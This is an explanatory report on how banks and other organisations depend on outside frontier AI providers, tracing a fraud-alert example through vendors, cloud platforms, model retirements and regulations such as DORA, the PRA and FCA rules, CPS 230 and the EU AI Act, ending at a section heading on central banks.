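# Relying on outside providers of frontier AI: assurance, audit, access and dependence

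## What does an organisation depend on when it uses someone else's frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Its provider is the company that develops it and offers it to others, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A user organisation, which EU law calls a deployer, is a bank, hospital, utility, public body or other organisation that uses the model in its own operations. The user organisation usually doesn't have a copy of the model. It sends text over a network and gets text back, while the model runs on machines that other companies own, alter and can switch off.

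Banks have rented computers and bought software for decades, and much of what is involved in using an outside provider's frontier model will be familiar to anyone who has managed an outsourcing contract. The difference is that the model shapes judgements about customers and money, and nobody, including the provider, can specify in advance what it will conclude in every case. A bank is the best example because finance has the most detailed rules and survey data on this kind of dependence.

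### One fraud alert, link by link

Suppose a bank customer tries to send £9,000 to an account they have never paid before. The bank's scoring system holds the payment, and an application passes the details to a frontier model. The model reads the payment history and drafts an assessment that the payment is probably a scam, with a recommendation to ring the customer. An analyst reads the draft and decides what to do. Fraud detection is a common use of AI in general. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 33% of respondents used AI for this purpose.

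The request begins in the bank's own application. If the bank built that application, the bank sees everything that happens there, writes the instructions sent to the model with the payment details, and can stop the process at any time.

Often a software vendor built the application instead. The vendor then writes the instructions, picks the model and may see the case data. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software to large organisations, made a mandatory change to its default models in June 2026. According to its *Now LLM Service updates*, ServiceNow retired Claude Sonnet 4.0, redirected those requests to Claude 4.5, and changed how much GPT-5 Mini reasons by default before answering. Snyder, writing for ServiceNow, told customers that the company had already tested its ready-made features on new model versions and that they didn't need to do anything. Those tests may well be good, but ServiceNow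 presumably did not run them on this bank's fraud cases.

The vendor, or the bank itself, may reach the model through a cloud platform, and the company that bills for the model may not be the one that runs it. On Amazon Bedrock, the model-rental service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS copies the provider's software into accounts that the provider cannot enter, so the provider sees neither logs nor prompts. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic operates Claude itself, even where the machines belong to Microsoft. Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may suspend a customer that breaks its rules or fails to answer its enquiries. AWS sends these enquiries to the email address on the account, so a bank could in principle lose its fraud assistant by missing an email.

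The organisation also depends on the provider, which trained the model and decides what it will refuse. The provider may also run classifiers (automatic filters that look for misuse) that can change which model answers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic could route cyber, biology and chemistry queries from Claude Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic put the frequency at under 5% of sessions. An alert that quotes malicious code from a phishing email might conceivably be rerouted this way. The provider can also end the service by retiring the model or refusing the customer.

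The lowest layer of dependence is chips and data centres. Claude on Microsoft's cloud runs on Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. A power failure at the data centre stops the alert at once. A chip shortage takes longer to affect the bank. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires old models to free capacity for new ones, so a shortage can lead to a notice that the bank's model is being retired.

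An organisation's suppliers can also depend on one another. Berry (2026) points out in *Data Risks* that Microsoft 365 Copilot sends data for its Claude features to Anthropic, which mostly uses AWS and Google data centres. A bank that uses Microsoft for one task and AWS for another may think it has spread its risk when it depends on AWS for both.

### Four routes to a model

How much of this chain the bank can see and steer depends on how it obtains the model.

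| Route | Who runs the model | Who may keep prompts and answers | Who decides when the model changes | What the bank mainly gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the provider | Provider | Provider | Bank, among versions still on offer | Custody of data, a say over retirement |
| Through a cloud platform | Platform or provider | Platform, provider or both | Bank, among versions the platform still offers | A simple answer to who handles the data |
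| Embedded in bought software | Whoever the vendor has hired | Vendor and its subcontractors | Mostly the vendor | Choice of model, often the detailed records |
| Open weights run in-house | Bank | Bank | Bank | Closed models, the provider's support |

An organisation that buys directly from the provider has the shortest supply chain and a single contract, but the provider sets the conditions. Banks have often asked for zero data retention, meaning that the provider stores nothing after answering. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company no longer normally offers this for its strongest models, and prompts and answers are stored for at least 30 days on every platform. Anthropic's reason is that a skilled attacker can spread misuse over many sessions and accounts so that no single exchange looks suspicious. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September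 2026, offers a compromise in which the monitoring data is stored in the customer's own cloud account and warnings go to the customer's staff. While that product rolls out, eligible customers can have zero retention on some of these models, but Anthropic may modify or withdraw this exception.

The terms for using a frontier model through a cloud provider changed twice within half a year. When Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers could use it only if they let AWS share their prompts with Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that AWS had dropped, without warning, the promise that had led regulated firms to choose Bedrock. By November AWS had changed the terms again. Under AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the prompts for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, and Anthropic receives nothing. A bank that assessed Fable 5 in June had to repeat the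 assessment. The bank can forbid retention across its whole organisation, but Fable then returns an error unless AWS has approved an exemption.

Foundry divides the work differently. Customers can choose Microsoft's or Anthropic's infrastructure for some models, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Even when a model runs on Microsoft's infrastructure, Anthropic processes the prompts, may review flagged ones, and keeps classifier scores and usage data on its own systems. InfoQ (2026) quoted a practitioner on Reddit who said that a client, a big Dutch bank, had barred the use of Claude through Foundry because of such arrangements. The worry is understandable, but one anonymous remark is weak evidence of how banks behave.

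Embedded models require the least work from the bank, which needs no engineers and keeps its existing contract, but they also give it the least information. In January 2026 Microsoft switched on Anthropic's models in Copilot for most commercial customers, with Anthropic as a subprocessor, meaning a subcontractor that handles customers' data under Microsoft's terms. Customers in the UK, the EU and the countries of the European Free Trade Association, such as Norway and Switzerland, had to switch them on themselves. Berry (2026) reported that by late July Microsoft had also enabled models that OpenAI runs on its own infrastructure. A new company could therefore enter a customer's supply chain without the customer buying anything. *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), published shortly before the January change, complained that the audit records lacked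 detail on when Copilot's Researcher agent had used Anthropic.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. If the bank runs one itself, no outsider sees the fraud alert, and the version stays the same until the bank replaces it. The bank must then supply the chips, the engineers, the security and all the monitoring. It still inherits another company's training choices, and it cannot run the models that providers keep closed. A middle option is to run an open-weight model on rented hardware. AWS, for example, stores flagged prompts for OpenAI's other models but exempts its open-weight ones. The choice also depends on the gap in ability between open-weight and closed models, which is changing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists open-weight models among the areas of notable progress since July.

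### What it would take to check the alert

Now suppose the model was wrong. The £9,000 was a genuine deposit on a flat, the analyst trusted the draft, and the customer lost the flat.

Whoever has to reconstruct what happened needs the payment details as the model received them, the instructions, the exact model version, the draft and the analyst's decision, each with a time. A system is auditable if it leaves enough reliable records to do this. If the vendor's log omits which model answered, investigators can't complete the reconstruction, even if everyone involved is honest.

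An audit is a systematic examination against stated criteria by someone independent of what they examine. For example, an outside examiner might draw 500 past alerts, count how many wrongly flagged an honest payment, and compare the result with a limit the bank had set beforehand. Assurance is a broader term for evidence that someone has checked and that justifies a stated degree of confidence in a claim. Both an audit and the bank's own tests can provide it. The evidence must be relevant to the specific claim, so a certificate that the provider stores data securely gives no assurance about wrongly frozen deposits.

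Accountability means that a named person or body must answer for the outcome and bear the consequences. British financial firms cannot pass it on to their suppliers. They remain responsible for their own supplier checks and contingency plans (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Accountability can still be unclear within a firm. In a 2024 survey, 84% of firms using AI told the Bank of England that they had someone accountable for their AI framework, yet most firms reported three or more accountable persons or bodies.

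How much of this effort an organisation should make depends on whether the operation is critical, meaning that its failure would seriously harm the organisation, its customers or the public. This depends on the activity rather than the model, since the same model may draft press releases in one department and help to hold payments in another. The 2024 survey used a related idea, materiality, which rates a use by its size (customers or money affected) and by its importance to business decisions and the firm's solvency. A use can rate low on size and still be critical to the few people it affects, for example if it delays their rent payments.

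The bank can judge how much its fraud desk depends on the model by considering what would happen if the model were unavailable for a day. If analysts could still read the cases, only more slowly, the operation is critical but the model is replaceable. If the bank has laid off half the analysts since adopting the model, the model has become critical too, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should. At Bank of England roundtables in February 2026, some participants expected switching providers to become harder as firms build models into agents across their core processes.

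### Why a general-purpose model is harder to assure than ordinary software

A conventional rule, such as "hold any payment above £5,000 to a new payee", gives the same answer every time. A language model picks each next word from a range of likely ones, so the same alert can produce two different drafts. Developers could once narrow the range with a setting called temperature, although a low temperature never guaranteed that answers would be identical or correct. Anthropic removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, and a request that includes it now fails. A tester therefore has to run each case several times and report an error rate, whereas the rule needs only one run per case.

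Ordinary software also comes with a specification, a written statement of what it should do, and testers check the software against it. No specification covers every message a fraudster might send, so the tester has to work from samples, which support only limited claims. If the model catches all of 1,000 test scams drawn at random from the cases it will meet, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 3 in 1,000, because a model that missed 3 in 1,000 would pass the whole test only about one time in twenty (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). That claim depends on the sample being random, and last year's scams are a poor sample of next year's because fraudsters change their methods. Results also depend on the instructions given to the model, as Snyder tells ServiceNow's customers, so a provider's published scores cannot replace a test of the model with the bank's own instructions.

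The organisation also depends on how long the provider keeps a model available. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 at the end of August and Fable 5.2 in November. A bank can avoid silent changes by using a pinned version, which the provider promises not to alter, but only until the provider withdraws it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November. Bedrock and one of the two Google services set their own retirement dates, and Anthropic advises cloud customers to look up the date that applies to them rather than wait for an email.

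Anthropic does not plan to retire Fable 5.2 before November 2027, so a bank can have a year of stability if it wants one. But sixty days is a short time in which to repeat months of testing on a critical operation, and the bank does not choose when the sixty days begin.

### How far finance already relies on outside AI

The best figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, and published on 26 October. Participation was voluntary (Whittaker, 2026). According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire. The data are self-reported, and the regulators warned that changes in respondents and scope limit comparison with earlier years.

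Third-party systems made up 39% of all the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, the third-party share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024. However, Wraight reports that highly material systems fell from 16% to about 7% of the total, even though their number grew. Highly material third-party systems therefore fell from roughly 5.6% to 3.7% of all reported systems, while their number must have grown by at least half. Some of that growth may come from a larger sample. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all systems, so a few heavy users strongly affect the percentages. The third-party category also covers all bought-in AI, not just frontier models, and generative AI accounted for 56% of systems overall.

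The figures on understanding are more relevant to the fraud desk. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party systems, against 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. Most of these firms' confidence in an outside system therefore rests largely on what the vendor tells and promises them. Respondents were assessing themselves and probably overstated their knowledge of both kinds of system, but it is hard to see how that could produce a gap of 53 points. Limited transparency was named as a major constraint on using third-party AI by 34%, and 54% reported difficulty applying their usual model-risk rules to vendors' models.

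Most firms still have a person make the final decision. DIGIT reports that 80% of firms completing the full survey had deployed AI agents but only 2% had given them broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes within a year.

Further down the supply chain, firms depend on the same few companies. The three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported, and the Treasury has designated four technology companies as critical third parties, which brings them under direct oversight by the financial authorities. If several banks run their fraud assistants on the same model through the same cloud, an outage disables all of them at once, which regulators call concentration risk. Today 40% of respondents rate critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63%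 expect to do so one to three years from now.

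## What must an organisation do by law before it relies on an outside model?

A bank may outsource a task, but it remains responsible for the result. This rule is older than AI and much the same in every major financial centre. In the EU, it is in Article 28 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. According to the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 28 DORA*, firms that buy in computing services "at all times, remain fully responsible" for meeting their legal obligations. A bank that wrongly freezes a customer's payment can't defend itself by showing that another company supplied the model. It may recover some money from the supplier, but the customer and the supervisor will still hold the bank responsible.

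Financial law requires a bank to do preparatory work before it uses a frontier model, keep records of that work and sometimes notify its supervisor. The bank does not generally have to ask permission.

### DORA, step by step

Suppose the bank wants a frontier model to screen payments at its Dublin subsidiary, where DORA applies. DORA covers information and communication technology (ICT) services, meaning digital services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis. Access to a model over a network easily fits that description. Open weights that the bank downloads and runs on its own machines probably don't, although hardware rented to run them would.

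The bank first decides whether the function is "critical or important" under DORA, meaning that its failure would materially impair the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with financial law. Payment screening very likely qualifies, because a bank whose screening stops must either release payments unchecked or hold them all. DORA requires an exit plan and stricter contract terms only for services that support such functions.

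A frontier model is hard to classify because it has no fixed purpose. A bank may use one for press releases in March and for payment screening by September, all under the same contract. The bank must also tell its supervisor when a function that relies on a supplier has become critical, so someone at the bank has to notice when staff put the model to a new use.

Before signing, the bank must make sure the supplier is suitable and meets appropriate security standards, and look for conflicts of interest. For critical functions, Article 29 also requires it to consider whether a long or complex chain of subcontractors would stop the bank from monitoring the service or the authorities from supervising the bank.

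Due diligence of this kind is better for assessing the supplier than for assessing its model. Accounts, security certificates and uptime records can show that a supplier is sound, but a firm can learn little from them about how often the model will mistake a house purchase for a scam. British firms have had the same difficulty. The FCA spoke to about 140 of them during 2025 and, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), concluded that firms find it a "challenge" to judge whether a supplier's AI activities fit their own risk frameworks. Assessments also go out of date quickly, as the changing data terms for Fable 5 on Bedrock showed.

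The bank then enters the contract in a register of all its ICT services. According to The Art of Service's *DORA-Art.28*, the firm must keep the register for each company and for the group, mark the contracts that support critical or important functions, report to its authority at least once a year on new arrangements, and hand over the full register on request. The authorities prescribe the format down to individual fields. The European Banking Authority's *Article 28* page lists official answers to questions about fields such as the code identifying a firm's direct parent company.

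If the bank buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, the register entry is simple. If the model arrives inside bought software, the contract names the software vendor, and the model's provider appears only as a subcontractor, and only if the bank knows about it. If the vendor switches on another company's model by default, the register becomes wrong even though the bank has signed nothing. The templates also describe contracts, companies and functions rather than model versions, so a bank could keep an accurate register and still not know that the model behind its fraud desk had changed.

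Article 29 of DORA is titled "Preliminary assessment of ICT concentration risk at entity level" (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 30 DORA*). It requires the bank to consider whether the new supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the bank would end up with several contracts with one supplier or with closely connected ones. The bank must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using more than one supplier.

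"Closely connected" naturally describes two companies in the same group. It is less clear that it covers a Microsoft contract and an AWS contract that both depend on AWS's data centres, as can happen with Copilot. Because the assessment is made "at entity level", ten banks can each correctly conclude that their own reliance on one model is tolerable and still share the risk of a single outage. Only someone who reads all ten registers can see that shared risk, which is one reason EU authorities collect them and oversee the most important suppliers directly.

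The last step before relying on the service is to prepare an exit plan. If the service supports a critical function, the bank must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its legal duties or harming clients. It must document, test and review the plan, identify alternatives, and work out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. A supplementing regulation, reproduced by Springlex (2024), also requires the bank to have a written policy for such services and to base the exit plan on plausible scenarios, with a timetable that fits the contract's termination terms.

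These provisions are written for a firm that mainly needs its data back when it leaves a supplier. With a frontier model there may be little to retrieve, because the bank already holds its payment records and its instructions. The bank instead loses months of evidence about how the model behaves on the bank's cases, which no supplier can transfer to a competitor's model. The timetable rule is therefore the hardest to meet. If the provider can retire a model on 60 days' notice and the bank needs four months to test a successor, the plan cannot work without an interim arrangement, such as extra analysts or a second model that the bank has already tested.

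Article 30 of DORA lists the terms the contract must contain and requires them to be in one written document. AFM, the Dutch financial markets authority, distinguishes terms that belong in every contract, such as the countries where the supplier processes data, from the additional terms required for critical functions. Whether a frontier provider will agree to all of them depends on bargaining power, but DORA binds the bank even if the provider refuses. A bank that can't obtain a mandatory term should not use that service for a critical function.

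### Britain, the United States and Australia

British rules lead to similar preparations, but they start from the service to the customer instead of the contract. Under the operational resilience rules, a bank must identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption it could allow before customers suffer intolerable harm. It must map the people, systems and suppliers behind each service, then test whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible circumstances. FIN.'s *FCA reflects on operational resilience regime one year on* reports that, after the rules had applied in full for a year, the FCA cited the 2025 disruptions at AWS, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare as evidence of why these preparations matter.

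The fraud desk can apply the test with simple arithmetic. Suppose it handles 2,000 held payments a day, has 60 analysts who each work seven hours, and has a tolerance of one day. With the model's draft, an analyst needs ten minutes per case, so the desk uses 333 of its 420 available hours. If each case takes 25 minutes without the draft, the desk needs 833 hours, or about 119 analysts, and the backlog exceeds the tolerance on the first day. The same calculation works for any technology, and the bank doesn't need to know how the model works internally.

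The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, also expects banks to notify it before they enter a material outsourcing arrangement and to plan for a "stressed exit", such as one caused by the supplier's insolvency. Lawyers could argue over whether renting a model counts as outsourcing, which usually means having a supplier do a task the firm would otherwise do itself. That question matters less under the final rules known as PS26/2, which A-Team Insight says reach beyond outsourcing. Forvis Mazars' *FCA new rules for reporting operational incidents and third parties* describes these rules as creating a single approach to reporting incidents and material third-party arrangements. A-Team Insight also warns that many firms keep the necessary information in several systems with different owners, so some will struggle to report it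 coherently.

The PRA's model risk principles, SS1/23, come closest to addressing whether the model's answers are any good. They apply to banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital. Their definition of "model" includes systems with qualitative inputs and outputs, so it covers a language model that reads a payment history and writes an assessment. A bank should satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated to the same standard as its own models. Many firms in the Bank of England survey reported difficulty with this, which is understandable because a validator can inspect the training data and assumptions of an in-house credit model but not those of a closed frontier model. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that SS1/23 predates widespread generative AI and does not explicitly address all of its risks. It adds that the regime for senior managers'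 personal accountability prescribes no responsibility for AI, so each firm has to decide who holds it.

US banking regulators issued joint guidance on third-party relationships in June 2023. It covers planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. The regulators expect banks to do more work when a supplier supports a critical activity, and say that using a third party doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and lawfully. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, so American banks have no direct equivalent of DORA's mandatory contract terms, but examiners will use the guidance when they judge a bank's practices.

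On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new American guidance on model risk to replace a 2011 framework (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance, which is closely related to payment screening, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets (Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*). KPMG (2026) adds that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but only if weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or breaches of law.

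The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are, in the OCC's words, "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI remains in scope. On an American version of the fraud desk, the guidance would therefore cover the scoring system that held the payment but not the frontier model whose output persuaded the analyst to keep holding it, although the frontier model is much harder to check.

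Banks are still expected to have controls for the models the guidance excludes. In the next sentence of the same footnote, the agencies say that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for whatever the guidance omits, as Roval AI, a vendor with an interest in the subject, points out in *SR 26-2 lands*. A commentary in American Banker likewise interprets the omission as a judgement about the pace of change rather than a sign that governance doesn't matter. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. That is probably true of safety in general, and the 2023 guidance still covers the purchase. But the 2026 text doesn't specify how much validation is enough for a language model. KPMG expects the agencies to ask for information on generative and agentic models next.

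Australian banks have less to classify for themselves, because payments count as a critical operation unless the bank can justify treating them otherwise. This rule is in CPS 230, a binding standard of the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority that took effect in July 2025. The standard also requires a bank to keep a register of material service providers and submit it to the authority every year. The bank must notify the authority within 20 business days of signing or materially changing an agreement for a service on which a critical operation relies. Its policy on service providers must also cover "fourth parties", the companies its suppliers depend on. An Australian bank that buys a fraud tool built on Claude therefore has to consider Anthropic, even though its contract is only with the tool's vendor.

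### What supervisors were asking in October 2026

On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision, talks with industry and its own testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the main areas as governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the Consumer Duty, the FCA's rule that firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the examples create no new requirements and that they address testing results across customer groups, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruption. The FCA repeated that firms are responsible for AI supplied by third parties. O’Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA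 guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* that the FCA also saw a risk of firms relying too heavily on those suppliers.

A bank using an outside model could most easily miss the need to test it across customer groups. A fraud assistant that wrongly holds 1% of legitimate payments overall might hold 4% of those from elderly customers, whose payments may look unusual for innocent reasons. The provider can't measure this difference because it doesn't know which customers are elderly. The bank does, so under the Consumer Duty it would struggle to justify not checking.

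Firms would be unwise to treat the examples as optional because they are not rules. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to produce evidence. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports warnings from lawyers that supervision and enforcement will follow failings the FCA found at more than 200 firms. Lawyers who advise on enforcement have some incentive to predict it, so their forecast calls for caution. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a more definite sign on the same day when she said that reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses. By that standard, a fraud model that almost blocked a day's salaries would be reportable even if an analyst caught the error.

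A month earlier, the FCA had reviewed firms that use frontier AI for cyber defence (summarised in Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). It advised them to consider who owns decisions about the models and whether they have suitable guardrails and specialist review. It also observed that finding a vulnerability helps only if the firm can understand and act on the finding.

Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were privately questioning banks about advanced models. The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The report relies on unnamed sources, but the questions are plausible and fairly easy to prepare for. A bank that tracks AI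 only through its supplier contracts may struggle to answer the question about Chinese technology, since an engineer can download an open-weight model without signing a contract. The same sources said the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

### The EU AI Act: deployer or provider?

Financial rules address a bank's ability to manage its suppliers, whereas the EU's AI Act, which applies across industries, addresses an AI system's effects on people. The Act's main duties for user organisations apply to the "high-risk" uses it lists, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness. That entry expressly excludes detecting financial fraud, so the duties would normally not apply to the payment-screening assistant, but they would apply to the same model if it were used to recommend overdraft limits. Under DORA, the payment-screening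 use can rank above the overdraft use, which reverses their order under the AI Act.

Article 26 requires a deployer of a high-risk system to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, and if it finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and notify the supplier and the authorities. It must keep any automatically generated logs that it controls for at least six months. It must also tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. A bank can meet some of these duties, including monitoring, through the governance and records that financial law already requires.

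Most banks would much prefer to remain deployers. The Act uses "provider" differently from most discussions of frontier models, to mean whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Users of general-purpose AI can meet the last condition without realising it. If a bank instructs a general assistant to score loan applicants, the bank may become the provider of a credit-scoring system without having trained anything. A bank that builds its own scoring application on a rented model is probably a provider from the start.

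The bank would then have to set up a risk management system, prepare technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The company that trained the model holds much of the information needed for those documents. Article 25 requires the original supplier of a repurposed system to cooperate and share information, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. Banks should therefore read a model's usage terms before they plan a lending tool, because such a restriction could leave them to meet these duties without the supplier's help.

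These duties are not yet in force because the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates start on 2 August 2028. A bank that chooses a model for lending today may well retire it before December 2027, but the application, the logs and the staff's habits will outlast it. The duties under DORA have not been postponed.

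### Hospitals and power grids

Health regulators focus on harm to patients. A hospital in England that introduces a health IT system must follow DCB0160, an NHS standard on clinical risk. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees the work. The hospital must keep a log of hazards and estimate how likely and how serious each one is. It must also write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in that hospital. The manufacturer must produce its own safety case under a companion standard.

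DORA contains nothing quite like this. A bank can complete every step from classification to exit plan without having to argue that the model treats customers acceptably. But a hospital's safety case can go out of date when the system it describes changes. If the company selling a note-taking tool built on a frontier model changes the model, the hospital has to consider whether its hazard log still holds, and it may be relying on the company to tell it about the change.

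North American electricity rules are much narrower. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's mandatory supply-chain standard, CIP-013, requires companies that run the grid to plan for cyber-security risks when they buy products and services for their more important control systems. The plan must cover how suppliers will disclose vulnerabilities and how the utility will check that software is genuine. The standard expressly excludes contract terms and whether the vendor keeps to them, both of which Article 30 of DORA governs.

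CIP-013 also concentrates on equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. It would cover a frontier model that controlled switches, but probably not one that drafted the maintenance schedule, even if a bad schedule caused a transformer to fail the following winter. A utility could therefore comply fully with CIP-013 without ever examining the model its engineers rely on most.

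### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

British regulators have declined to write special rules for AI. According to A&O Shearman (2026), when the FCA launched a review of AI in retail finance in January 2026, it argued that its existing rules focus on outcomes and "mitigate many of the risks associated with AI". The House of Commons Treasury Committee had just criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for taking a "wait and see" approach. The Committee called on the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what assurance senior managers need. It also recommended AI-specific stress tests and urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the same deadline.

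In April, a deputy governor of the Bank rejected the charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), pointing to model risk principles that are neutral about technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. The letter also cites a 2022 consultation in which many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to safe adoption. This shows that firms did not find the rules obstructive, but it is weak evidence on the Committee's concern that the rules might not protect customers. The two sides were closer on stress tests than their language suggests. Breeden agreed that the tests are valuable and described work to include AI scenarios in cyber and operational testing.

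The FCA published *The Mills Review*, the report of its January review, in July. According to Slaughter and May (2026), it concluded that the framework remains broadly fit for purpose for now, with no separate AI rulebook. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that the accountability regime for senior managers and the Consumer Duty stay as they are, although the FCA will examine which activities fall within its remit. TheCityUK, which represents British financial services, asked for targeted clarity on cases involving complex supply chains and unregulated technology companies. Some of its members wanted worked examples, while others wanted further clarification only for well-evidenced problems.

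The case for technology-neutral rules looks stronger when compared with the American approach. British rules cover a bank's use of a new kind of model from the first day, because the bank's duties depend on the service and the harm. American model risk guidance for banks does not cover generative AI. Neutral rules also spare supervisors from defining "generative" or "agentic" in a text that may have to last fifteen years, as the 2011 American framework did.

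The Committee was nevertheless right that firms needed more help in applying the rules, and later events partly support its view. The Treasury has now designated four technology companies. The FCA published its examples in October, but they add no new requirements and fall short of the comprehensive guidance the Committee requested. A detailed AI rulebook for banks would still not close the largest gap, because it would not give them the information they lack, which the providers hold. Most firms in the Bank's survey did not claim deep knowledge of their third-party systems, although they already had a clear duty to understand them.

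British accountability rules work tolerably well while a named person approves each decision, but they will be harder to apply when nobody reviews the model's output. If an agent released or blocked thousands of payments an hour, a senior manager would be responsible for decisions that nobody at the bank had seen. Few firms have given agents broad autonomy so far. According to Breeden's letter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

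## Who oversees the providers themselves?

A bank can examine Anthropic or AWS much less thoroughly than it can examine its own fraud desk. Every other customer has the same problem, because each makes its inquiries alone to a supplier that serves thousands. Financial authorities have therefore begun to oversee some suppliers directly, and several governments have passed laws aimed at the developers of frontier models. These efforts barely overlap so far, because the financial authorities oversee the resilience of technology companies, mostly in cloud and data services, while the laws on developers mainly concern catastrophic risks and documentation.

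### Why checks by each customer fall short

Suppose 1,000 financial firms each spend 300 hours a year questioning the same provider about its security, recovery plans and subcontractors. That is 300,000 hours, about a year's work for 180 people, and most of the firms get the same answers. A team of 20 examiners could examine the provider more thoroughly with about a ninth of the staff time, if it had the power to demand documents.

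Individual customers don't have that power. A bank's strongest threat is to leave, and the provider knows how long the bank would need to test a replacement. More competition would help, but it may be slow to arrive. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* reports that the AI Consortium, a Bank of England group that brings together UK financial leaders, attributed concentration to underlying characteristics of AI. If the group is right, banks can't count on competition to improve their terms.

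Even a bank with strong bargaining power would protect itself less than society needs. Suppose 20 banks screen payments with the same model, and each could keep a tested second model ready for £1 million a year. Each bank expects one serious outage in ten years, which would cost it £5 million. A backup would save it only £500,000 a year on average, so it doesn't buy one. But if all 20 banks stop at once, shops can't pay suppliers and employers can't pay wages, and people and businesses outside the banks lose another £400 million. The total loss is £500 million, or £50 million a year on average, while backups for all 20 banks would cost £20 million a year.

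*AI and systemic risk* (2025), by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, discusses AI policy partly in terms of externalities, which are costs that fall on outsiders. An authority can respond to such costs by making banks hold backups or by making the provider more resilient. The provider needs to make most resilience improvements only once for all its customers.

### The central banks' argument

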